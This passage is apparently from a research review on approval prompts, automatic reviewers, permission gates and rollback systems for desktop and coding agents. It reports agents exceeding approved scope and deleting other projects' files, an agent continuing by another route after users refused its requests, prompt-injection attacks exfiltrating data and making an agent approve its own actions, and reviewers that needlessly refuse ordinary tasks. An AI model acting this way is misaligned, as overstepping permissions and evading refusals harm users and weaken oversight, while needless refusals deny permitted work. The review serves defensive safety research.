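| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

Not every approval here was a mistake. Calling the airport is harmless and perhaps useful, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. Without the airport call, the overall approval rates fall to 32, 40 and 61 per cent. The timesheet approvals are harder to explain this way, since the deletion was permanent and nobody had asked for it. Fatigue and obscure wording are also poor explanations, because participants saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language.

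People in the rules group mostly avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions the tasks required.

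The most cautious people may have written the "never" rules and so seen fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts. This can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Before the simulated day, Yan had also asked participants which kinds of action an assistant should never take. Participants in the rules group later saw prompts for 56 actions of kinds they had ruled out, and approved 24 of them.

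The experiment can't show why people with their own rules approved more, because the three systems differed in several ways at once. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. The original random sample showed a similar 25-point gap between the rules group and people asked to approve every action, but its rules group had only 16 people. Nobody risked real money or files. The session took about 11 minutes, so the results don't show how people behave after months of prompts.

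### Too many prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing many. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle prompts from agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They interviewed 18 people between June and August, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. One in three said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another described skipping review altogether when a deadline was three hours away.

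Users generally paid little attention to requests, but they paid more to some than to others. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This extra attention helps only if a prompt appears and the user can recognise the risk from it.

These figures are self-reports from volunteers, who may care more about permissions than most users and may overstate how carefully they read. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reported less care. In the screening questions, only 3 of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. That sample is too small to estimate how common the habit is.

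Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93 per cent approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. Tired users might approve that often, but so might careful users whose agent mostly asks to do harmless things. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how many of the approved requests a careful user would have refused. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same decision made automatically next time.

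Fatigue can also lead people to turn prompts off. In 80 of the 105 reports that Zhong and colleagues traced partly to users, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. The researchers attribute this to users otherwise having to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Better wording would have made no difference in these 80 cases, because the user had chosen not to see the prompts. The reports can't show how many people use automatic approval without trouble.

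### Prompts that say too little

In 31 of the 105 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script changed "hello" to "replaced" on one line, but a user without programming experience would have struggled to work that out.

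A short command can be just as hard to judge. The command `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in the file setup.py, so the prompt shows the file's name but not what the code does. Zhong and colleagues give another example, `cargo build`, a routine command for building software written in the Rust programming language. If the project depends on a malicious package, the build that the user approved can secretly read their SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers.

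A prompt that shows only an app's name gives the user even less information. A user who sees "Mail" knows where the agent will click, but not whether it will read or delete a message, or whether a link will open in another app.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a fuller prompt helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

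The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
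| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last prompt contained the same facts as the log but connected them. In the invoice case, for example, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows. Connecting the facts may have reduced harmful approvals further, but the evidence is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the difference from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt.

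Such a prompt also needs a reliable record of where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that recorded every tool call and its effects. A harness that has only the screen position of a click couldn't produce the same statement.

Even a prompt that names exactly what the agent wants may not reveal whether the task requires it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed responses from 203 people who imagined training a personal assistant and made 20 decisions about sharing data with it. In five of these decisions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

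All but 3 per cent of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. They shared it 78.2 per cent of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They did this even though the researchers had asked about privacy beforehand and attached a warning to every decision, which probably made participants more careful than usual.

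Feeling confident also doesn't show that a review has worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' work on code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Yan's participants similarly reported a high level of control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

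The agent may also mislead the person checking it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) put 303 people through scenarios in which a compromised agent tried to deceive them, and only 8.6 per cent noticed the attack. Specialists were more susceptible in some scenarios. An approval prompt that relies on the agent's own description of its action would be a poor safeguard against such an attack.

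### Consent before the harmful action is known

Even if users read an app approval prompt carefully, it can't warn them about specific risks the agent hasn't seen yet. In the allotment example, the prompt for the email program could have warned about links in general, but not about the one that ended the tenancy, because Claude hadn't yet opened the council's message.

The same happens with lasting approvals for tools. Li, Khabra and colleagues describe a user who lets an agent search files for pricing information and chooses "Always Allow". The agent later uses the same search tool on the user's whole home folder, and no new prompt appears because the tool's name hasn't changed. The Codex prompt for replacing one word carried a similar risk because it included an option to turn off future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that can edit many other files too.

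Li, Khabra and colleagues collected 50 real work sessions from six software developers to see how often an agent goes beyond an earlier approval. Among 1,435 tool calls, they identified 291, about a fifth, that exceeded what the user had previously authorised. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project's folder deleted a folder belonging to another project. A standing "Always Allow" would, by design, have caught none of the 291. Exceeding an earlier approval doesn't mean that an action caused damage, and most of these calls were probably harmless.

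Their user study suggests that people will accept narrower lasting approvals if the prompt offers them. The 16 participants completed tasks with ordinary prompts and with prompts that let them limit an approval, for instance to one folder. They chose a lasting approval in 13.3 per cent of decisions with the ordinary prompts and in 46.3 per cent with the narrower options. These figures do not show whether participants caught more harmful actions.

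Early Android phones asked for permissions when the user installed an app, and 2012 research cited by Hossain and colleagues found that few people paid attention to those screens or understood them. Phones have since largely moved to asking when an app needs something, such as the user's location. Wu and colleagues argue that this suits phones because an app needs only a few such resources, whereas an agent may need many pieces of data for a single request. Asking at that point gives the user more context, but with an agent it also brings back the problem of too many prompts.

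An agent can stay within the permissions a user granted and still surprise them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, either. Another interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals.

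Advance decisions can work better when they forbid something. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked all the overreach in that category without blocking any necessary actions. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask", perhaps because they didn't know what requests would come up that day.

### The case for prompts

An approval prompt may be a person's last chance to stop an irreversible action. About half of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they check an agent's work after it finishes. Checking afterward can be enough for code stored in Git, but it is too late for a message the agent has already sent.

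Prompts also stop many unwanted actions. Without prompts or any other control, Yan's assistant would have carried out all seven overreach actions, whereas people asked to approve every action blocked about six in ten. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people rejected 45 per cent of the harmful requests with even the least informative prompt, and 76 per cent with the best one. Those who saw the best prompt still approved 86 per cent of the harmless requests.

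People also respond to mistakes they can see. In Wu and colleagues' study, 68 per cent of participants told the assistant never to share some item when all the requested data were necessary, and about 79 per cent did so when the requests included unnecessary data. Participants were also wary of sensitive information and withheld Social Security numbers in 46 per cent of cases where the task needed them.

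Supervision may also help when an agent works through a screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Participants completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator. Hossain and colleagues reported that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added mental effort. None of these studies tested a single approval for a whole desktop app, so the results support asking about particular actions or watching the agent work more than approving an entire app.

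Better prompts take longer to read. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each, while the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds. At that pace, 18 decisions would take about ten minutes instead of just over two. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but few people would accept such a delay before every click. The delay would be easier to justify before a payment or a permanent deletion, if the harness could identify those clicks. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest stating in each prompt whether the action can be undone, and reserving stronger warnings for actions that can't.

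The experiments may overstate how well prompts work in daily use. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's if overreach counts as harm, so participants were often reminded to be suspicious. A real agent might make hundreds of reasonable requests before a bad one, and by then the user may be approving out of habit. But people may also guard their own money and files more closely than a fictional user's.

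## Can the agent recognise an irreversible step before taking it?

An agent can sometimes recognise an irreversible step before taking it, but not reliably. Developers can train a model to pause before it pays for something or submits a form, and a harness can have a second model check each action. In tests so far, these safeguards either missed many harmful actions or interrupted ordinary work, and some did both.

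### Why a click is hard to judge

A named tool gives the harness a good indication of what an action will do. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin et al., 2026) points out that most recent work on making agents both safe and useful has studied structured tools like this, which provide "explicit action semantics".

Little of that information is left when the agent uses a screen. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small browser agents from Microsoft that work from up to three recent screenshots and a shortened web address. The model outputs one of 17 kinds of action, such as a left click at x = 482, y = 314. None is "delete", "send" or "pay". A click on "Next" and a click on "Confirm delete" are the same kind of action with different coordinates. Pressing Enter can have the same effect as either click, so a rule that checked only clicks would miss it.

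Fara1.5 also writes a short note before each action, for example that it will click 24 November to choose a check-in date. The note describes only the intended action, so a reviewer could approve a click on "Cancel" that then lands on "Delete". On a test of finding controls in high-resolution professional software, the middle-sized Fara1.5 model picked the right spot 66.2 per cent of the time when it could zoom in first, and 58.0 per cent when it couldn't. It scored 94.0 per cent on an easier test. Larger models may be more accurate.

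An agent that reads the accessibility tree can also give its harness the button's label, but a label such as "OK" means little without the rest of the window.

### Training a model to stop

One approach is to teach the model itself when to ask. Awadallah and colleagues use the term "critical points" for steps at which an agent should consult the user before acting. Microsoft trained the previous model, Fara-7B, never to go past one, so it could fill in an order but not place it. Fara1.5 learned to ask for permission and then finish the job. Its training examples came from this process:

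1. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, attempts a task in a browser while another model plays the user and answers its questions.
2. A judge model considers whether the user has authorised the irreversible action, whether the request includes all the details of the task, and whether it includes the personal information needed.
3. The three yes-or-no answers give eight types of task, each with its own expected behaviour. If the user asks for a standard room on certain dates, the agent should fill in what it knows, ask for the rest, and get permission before submitting. If the user has said "Submit when complete", it shouldn't ask for permission again.
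4. A further check compares what the agent did with what it should have done. The researchers discard any attempt that crossed a critical point without approval, along with attempts that failed the task or wasted steps.
5. Fara1.5 learns to imitate the remaining attempts, including the action that pauses and puts a question to the user.

The model also needs examples of finishing irreversible steps, and real shops and mailboxes are a bad place to collect them. The researchers barred GPT-5.4 from irreversible actions on live websites and built six replica sites instead, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. They reset each site's database between attempts. A judge could compare the database before and after each attempt to check that the agent had made the intended change and no other.

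All three sizes of Fara1.5 stopped at critical points at a rate "in line with" Fara-7B's, so learning to complete purchases doesn't seem to have made the model less likely to stop. However, the comparison doesn't show how many critical points either model misses. The published task scores are also a poor measure of needless questions, because asking them had little effect on the scores. No user was present during those tests, so the harness answered every question with a fixed reply telling the model to continue without crossing a critical point.

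Permission given at the start also has a weakness, because a user who says "Submit when complete" hasn't yet seen the final page, which might show a cancellation fee or a different price. And an agent can stop following a trained habit when it meets an obstacle, as OpenAI warned in its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Fixed labels with a model judge

A harness can make the check itself, so that it doesn't depend on the acting model choosing to ask. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. Before any action runs, it goes through a component called ActionGuard, which uses a label that the developer has given to each type of action:

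- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The harness asks the user.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling. The harness carries out the action.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A judge model decides whether the user has to approve it.

The fixed labels handle the easy cases predictably and with little computation. But for an agent that works mainly by clicking, most of the actions that matter fall into the "maybe" group, so the judge model makes nearly all the difficult decisions. Even an upload could become a series of "maybe" clicks if the agent used an ordinary file window instead of a separate upload action.

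Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each, running three tasks at once, one of which was to order a pizza. Six saw little risk in adding an item to the shopping cart and thought the system didn't need to ask first. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Two preferred more prompts than were strictly necessary, so a prompt that annoys one user may reassure another. Four wanted to be able to change what the agent was about to do, as well as approve or reject it.

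Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None succeeded against the default settings. Those settings also included isolated containers, a browser without the user's logins, and user approval of new plans, so the result doesn't show how well the judge performed on its own. With the protections switched off, the agent followed planted instructions to send out private access keys, and to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions. OpenAI prevents this kind of self-approval by forbidding Codex to operate its own app.

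### Harm from ordinary requests

Most safety tests give the agent a malicious request or plant an instruction for it to find. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request is innocent. In 159 of them, the danger is already on the computer or the web, such as a phishing page or a fake pop-up. In the other 141, it comes from what the agent does, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords to an outsider. The benchmark measures harm rather than irreversibility, but the two overlap heavily; for example, the agent can't undo the leak of a password once an outsider has read it.

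A task counts against an agent if any of three runs ends in harm, so the rates are higher than for a single run. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0 per cent of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0 per cent. The open-source agents that worked without a second model all exceeded 90 per cent. Sonnet leaked data in 23 of the 25 tasks that carried that risk, and Opus in 11. Sonnet sabotaged the system in six of the 14 tasks that carried that risk, and Opus in three. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so these rates may not hold for its current ones.

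When either Claude model refused a task, it nearly always did so at the first step. After the fifth step, refusals fell to one or two tasks per step. But the irreversible step often comes late, after the agent has found the file, opened the message and filled in the address. If the request looked harmless at the start, the model seldom stopped before clicking "Send".

Ding and colleagues found three kinds of failure in the recordings:

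- **The agent never looked.** Both models followed a project's written instructions and ran its setup script without opening the script to see what it did.
- **The agent saw the problem and carried on.** Opus read out an abusive message word for word and then sent it. In another task, it noted that a website was for gambling and went on to write a betting strategy.
- **The agent fell for a disguise.** Sonnet often treated fake pop-ups as real system messages, while Opus worked out that one wasn't a genuine Chrome dialog.

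A more capable model helped mostly with the third kind and much less with the first. No reviewer that looks only at the screen could do better on the first kind, because the evidence was in a file nobody had opened.

Dividing a task into small instructions made Sonnet more likely to cause harm. Some systems have one model plan the work and another operate the screen. The researchers reran 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when it received the user's request directly but carried out when a planner passed it instructions in pieces. This time, Sonnet caused harm in 27.9 per cent of the tasks when given the original request and in 79.1 per cent when given the planner's full list of small instructions. An instruction to type a username doesn't show that the login page is fake or that a bank transfer comes next.

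The planner also refused more often when it had to describe more of the task at once. It refused five of 80 tasks when each instruction could cover only two on-screen steps, and 15 when a single instruction covered all 20. A reviewer that judges clicks one at a time would probably have the same difficulty, so it needs to see the user's request and the earlier steps as well as the latest screenshot.

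### Fewer misses, more needless stops

Some products, including Codex and Anthropic's Chrome extension, can have a model review actions in place of the user. In Yan's experiment, the automatic reviewer caught every overreach but also stopped three necessary actions. The test used only 18 scripted actions, which is far too few to estimate an error rate.

Ding and colleagues tested a reviewer, MirrorGuard, on a larger scale. At each step, it examines the current screen and the agent's reasoning. If it detects a risk, it rewrites the reasoning, which leads the agent to refuse. With the open-source agent EvoCUA-8B, it cut the share of OS-BLIND tasks that ended in harm from 94 per cent to 16 per cent. However, the protected agent also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell only from 95 per cent to 52.3 per cent.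 The researchers couldn't test MirrorGuard with Claude because MirrorGuard has to replace the model's reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't let outsiders access.

Telling the agent to look out for harmful actions had mixed results. On 50 tasks that Opus had failed in all three runs, a safety instruction halved its failures. Sonnet's failure rate fell from 98 per cent to 84, and EvoCUA-8B's didn't change. Part of Opus's improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose tasks it had always failed.

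Kang and colleagues tried to train an agent to do less harm without making it useless. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on demonstrations of 2,199 ordinary tasks, 460 tasks in which the agent avoided a hazard and still finished, and 81 refusals. They then varied the mixture while keeping the amount of training the same.

| Demonstrations used in training | OS-BLIND tasks ending in harm | OSWorld tasks completed |
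|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 95.0% | 41.8% |
| Ordinary tasks | 93.3% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 32.3% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| All three kinds | 33.7% | 49.7% |

Getting better at ordinary tasks barely reduced harm. The 81 refusals accounted for most of the reduction, but adding more lowered task completion by over five percentage points without reducing harm further. A final round of training on ordinary tasks raised completion to 54.2 per cent and harm slightly, to 35.7 per cent.

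The harm figure doesn't distinguish an agent that avoided the danger and finished the task from one that refused, or from one that failed before it could do any damage, so an agent that did nothing would score zero. The completion figure doesn't separate needless refusals from mistakes. Even so, the best-balanced model still caused harm in a third of the risky tasks and completed only about half of the ordinary ones.

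### A gate based on what tools can do

If an agent acts through named tools, its harness can decide when to ask the user without relying on a model's judgement. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a gate, built on their reversibility classes, by replaying recordings of agents at work. Once the agent has read any data, the gate also treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

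The 2,158 recordings came from two existing benchmarks. In 1,209 of them, nobody was attacking the agent. In the rest, someone had planted an instruction, and the attack succeeded in 47. The researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action and checked whether each rule would have paused it for approval.

| Rule for when to ask | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 | Approval points in the 1,209 benign runs |
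|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| For actions that write, but not those that read | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility gate, with web reading classed as ordinary | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate caught 11 more attack actions than the simple read-or-write rule and needed only nine more approvals in the benign runs. If it doesn't account for the risk of leaking data through web reading, it does no better than the simple rule, as the last row shows. Opening a web page looks like a read, but it sends the address to an outside server, and an attacker can have the agent put private data in that address.

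The 29-out-of-29 result is also narrower than it sounds, because it excludes the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't link to one action. All the recordings are of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and nobody was there to answer the prompts. Pausing an action for approval prevents it only if the user refuses, and people in the experiments described earlier often approved.

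Like the simple rule, the gate would have interrupted a lot of harmless work. It would have required approval at 1,904 points, more than one in five of the actions in the benign runs. Of the 770 benign runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt. Some prompts would be welcome, such as those before a refund or a booking, but a user who wanted to leave the agent to work alone would usually have had to come back to respond to one.

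A gate like this also needs accurate information about each tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's maker can mark it as read-only, as destructive, or as reaching outside systems, and a harness can ask for approval before using a tool marked destructive. The protocol's specification warns against trusting these marks unless they come from a trustworthy source. Waghmare and Sufi converted the marks into their five classes and compared the results with their draft labels for 481 tools. The two sets of labels differed for 118 tools, about a quarter.

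For 61 tools, the disagreement would change whether the user saw a prompt. Relying on the marks would skip the prompt for 20 tools that needed one according to the draft labels, and add it for 41 that didn't. Ten tools had marks that made them look like harmless reads but were labelled irreversible in the draft. The marks also can't express compensation, so an action the user could make up for with modest effort is marked as either safer or more dangerous than it is. These disagreements don't establish whether the marks or the draft labels are right in a given case, because the human review showed that the draft labels are disputed too.

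### What a low miss rate means over many actions

Even a reviewer that rarely fails will let something through if it has enough chances. If it misses a share *m* of the irreversible steps it should stop, the chance of at least one miss in *n* such steps is:

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one miss is about 18 per cent over 20 steps and 63 per cent over 100. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1 per cent lowers the chance over 100 steps to about 10 per cent. Only steps that needed a stop count towards *n*, so an agent that mostly reads and scrolls will take much longer to reach 100.

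The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk and that misses are independent, so one miss doesn't change the chance of another. The results for Claude 4.5 Opus on OS-BLIND suggest that this is far from true when an agent repeats a task. The model caused harm at least once in 144 of the 300 tasks, and in all three runs of 89 of them. If every run had carried the same independent risk, the 144 tasks would imply a rate of about 20 per cent per run, and only about two tasks would have gone wrong all three times.

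Misses therefore seem to cluster on particular kinds of task. For the same average miss rate, clustering makes a record with no misses more likely than the formula gives, because many users will never encounter the kind of step their agent gets wrong. Users who do encounter it may see the same mistake repeatedly, and running the task again won't protect them much.

Needless stops add up in the same way. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them irreversible, and its reviewer misses one in ten of the irreversible actions and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they would be respectable for any of the systems above. The user would see nine necessary prompts among about 50 needless ones, and one irreversible action would go ahead without a prompt. A stricter reviewer might catch that action, but it would probably also produce more needless prompts,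 and people who see too many prompts tend to stop reading them.

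## What limits the damage when a permission prompt fails?

When a user approves something they shouldn't have, or the agent never asks, the damage depends on whether the action can be reversed and how much the agent could access. Researchers have built one system that holds back an agent's file changes until the user accepts them, and another that lets the agent work on a copy of the whole desktop. Neither can recall a message or payment once it has been sent. Preventing those mistakes requires restricting what the agent can do beforehand, which also blocks some of the work people want it to do.

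### Holding file changes back

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, also built a remedy called YoloFS. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, and it sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. Their example is the `cargo build` command described earlier, in which a malicious package tries to steal the user's SSH key. This time it also tries to change a settings file:

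1. The agent runs the command, and no prompt appears.
2. The package tries to read the key. YoloFS pauses it and asks the user whether to allow a read of that particular file. The user refuses.
3. The package changes the settings file. YoloFS makes the change in a separate copy and leaves the real file alone.
4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of what the command changed and what the user refused.
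5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the command, and tries a different package.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them.

Staging keeps an agent's changes separate from the real disk until the user accepts them. The agent sees its changes as already made, so it can keep working. If it deletes a folder, the folder disappears from its view but stays on the real disk until the user accepts the deletion. The agent can't accept its own changes. If Nick Davidov's agent had worked this way, its `rm -rf` would have left his wife's photographs in place, and the changes listed for review would have included their deletion.

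Snapshots let the agent undo one command without losing the rest of the session. YoloFS also keeps the changes the agent abandons, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

Staging can't protect secrets such as passwords, because an agent can't unread a file. YoloFS therefore controls access to sensitive files before the agent opens them, using what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission. A file or folder can have one of five settings: allow, ask, ask before writing, read only, or deny. A file without its own setting inherits that of the nearest folder above it. The user can change a setting during the task, and if nobody answers a prompt in time, YoloFS refuses the request. The setting applies no matter which command tries to access the file, so an agent can't get around it by using Python instead of `rm`.

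Git offers some of the same protection, but it tracks only selected files inside a project. Its history also sits in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete, as the developer with the 614 junctions discovered. Some filesystems can return a whole disk to an earlier state, but that may discard work the user has done since then.

### How well staging worked

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted source files. They ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and gave it no hint to look for trouble.

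Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three, it saw the changes but judged them normal. One script had copied a project's source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder, which the agent took to be part of publishing the project. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

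No users took part, so the test didn't measure how many people would have caught those three. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test based on real programming work, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. Nobody would check a list that long line by line, and a tired user might accept it as readily as a permission prompt. Staging still gives the user more time to notice a mistake, and a list of actual deletions is more informative than a command.

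The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, to see whether YoloFS got in the way.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS prompted users less often than Claude Code mainly because it never prompted for work inside the project folder, where Claude Code alone averaged 0.8 prompts per task. Outside the folder, YoloFS averaged 0.9 prompts and Claude Code 1.1. Codex matched YoloFS on prompts, but it allows every change inside a project without keeping a way to undo it. YoloFS read and wrote files about as fast as the ordinary Linux filesystem, and committing those 100,000 files took an additional 3.5 seconds.

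For a desktop agent, the larger problem is that YoloFS runs only on Linux and stages only the changes made by commands the agent runs through it. If the agent clicked "Delete" in a file manager the user had opened normally, the file manager would change the real disk. To stage the effects of clicks as well, a system has to run the apps themselves inside the boundary.

### Copying a live desktop

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole desktop inside a container, an isolated environment that shares the host computer's operating-system kernel. The container holds the running programs, their memory, the files, the open windows and the clipboard. Before a task, TClone forks the container, creating a copy for the agent to work in while the user carries on in the original. If the agent causes damage, the user can discard the copy or return it to an earlier version. If the agent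 succeeds, the user can adopt the copy or merge selected files from it.

Copying a desktop normally takes too long to do before every risky step. TClone saves time by copying very little at first. It briefly freezes the original, records which programs are running and how they relate to one another, and rebuilds the same arrangement in a new container. The two containers share the same memory and files until one of them changes something, and then the system makes a separate copy of only that part. TClone saves a permanent record in the background so the agent doesn't have to wait.

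Huang and colleagues timed TClone on more than 600 tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. They compared it with KVM, which copies a full virtual machine, and CRIU, which saves a container to disk and then restores it.

- **Making a copy:** up to 4.9 times faster than KVM and 3.4 times faster than CRIU.
- **Completing a task, including the time the model takes to respond:** up to 1.9 and 1.5 times faster.
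- **Keeping 16 copies at once:** about 10 seconds to create them and 9 GB of memory, compared with more than 50 seconds and about 14 GB for CRIU.

Several copies are useful because an agent can try different approaches in parallel and keep the best result. But these measurements cover only speed and memory. They show that making a copy before each risky step is practical, but not how often a copy would save a user's data. Merging is also a weak point because the user may have edited the same file while the agent was working. TClone relies on existing merge tools and asks a person about conflicts. It also needs a modified Linux kernel and requires users to keep their everyday desktop inside its containers, so Mac and Windows users can't install it.

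### Where rollback stops

TClone can't unsend an email or reverse an online payment. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the copied desktop deletes only the agent's record of having sent the email. TClone also can't restore a record the agent changed on an employer's server or a file it deleted from an online account.

Running agents in parallel can make this worse. If agents on four copies of a desktop each try a different way to book a hotel room, and nothing stops them from completing the booking, the user may end up with four bookings. Discarding three of the copies doesn't cancel the bookings made on them.

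TClone closes a desktop's connections to outside servers when it copies the desktop, because a server can't sensibly treat two desktops as one. Each copy must reconnect, which gives the system a chance to intervene. Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the copy's network access, holding outgoing actions until the user accepts the result, or asking for approval first. Holding actions extends staging to messages such as emails, but it works only while the next step doesn't depend on a reply. An agent can't hold back a flight booking, for example, if it needs the airline's confirmation before booking a connecting train.

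Researchers have paid much less attention to reversing an agent's actions than to what it remembers. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any way to undo what an agent had done because of it. None reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded or what resources it required.

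Even the count of 27 is generous, because it includes systems that restore an agent's own memory and systems that compensate for a half-finished task. Systems that reverse an effect in the outside world are rarer still. The survey is incomplete, and it covers agents with lasting memory rather than desktop agents specifically. But its search specifically included work on rollback and related topics, so the shortage probably isn't a result of searching in the wrong place.

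### How much power a task needs

If nobody can reverse an effect, the remaining option is to keep the agent from causing it. Huang and colleagues recorded desktop tasks such as browsing and programming to measure how much of its access an agent uses. The computer offered more than 400 system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or contact a server) and held more than 100,000 files. The agent used about a quarter of the system calls and a tiny fraction of the files. People doing the same tasks also used a small share.

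Much of the access a desktop agent has goes unused and could be removed. TClone records what each application uses when a person operates it, then limits the agent to roughly that. An agent doing a browser task, for instance, would have no access to the user's SSH keys. The method has trouble with agents that write scripts, since the person in the recording didn't need any, and with tasks such as installing software, which can involve almost any part of the machine.

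Removing unused authority doesn't make the authority that remains safe. An agent asked to tidy a mailbox must be able to delete messages, so it can also delete the wrong ones. A more precise limit has to depend on what the user asked for.

### Rules that depend on the request

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, describe a system called CSAgent that allows an action only when it fits the user's purpose and the circumstances. For deleting a file, their example rules are:

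| What the user wants | What must be true before the agent deletes a file |
|---|---|
| To clear out temporary files | The file is in a designated temporary folder and is old enough |
| To remove a specific file | The user named the file, and the system doesn't need it |
| To organise files in bulk | The file is a confirmed duplicate or outdated version, and a recent backup exists |

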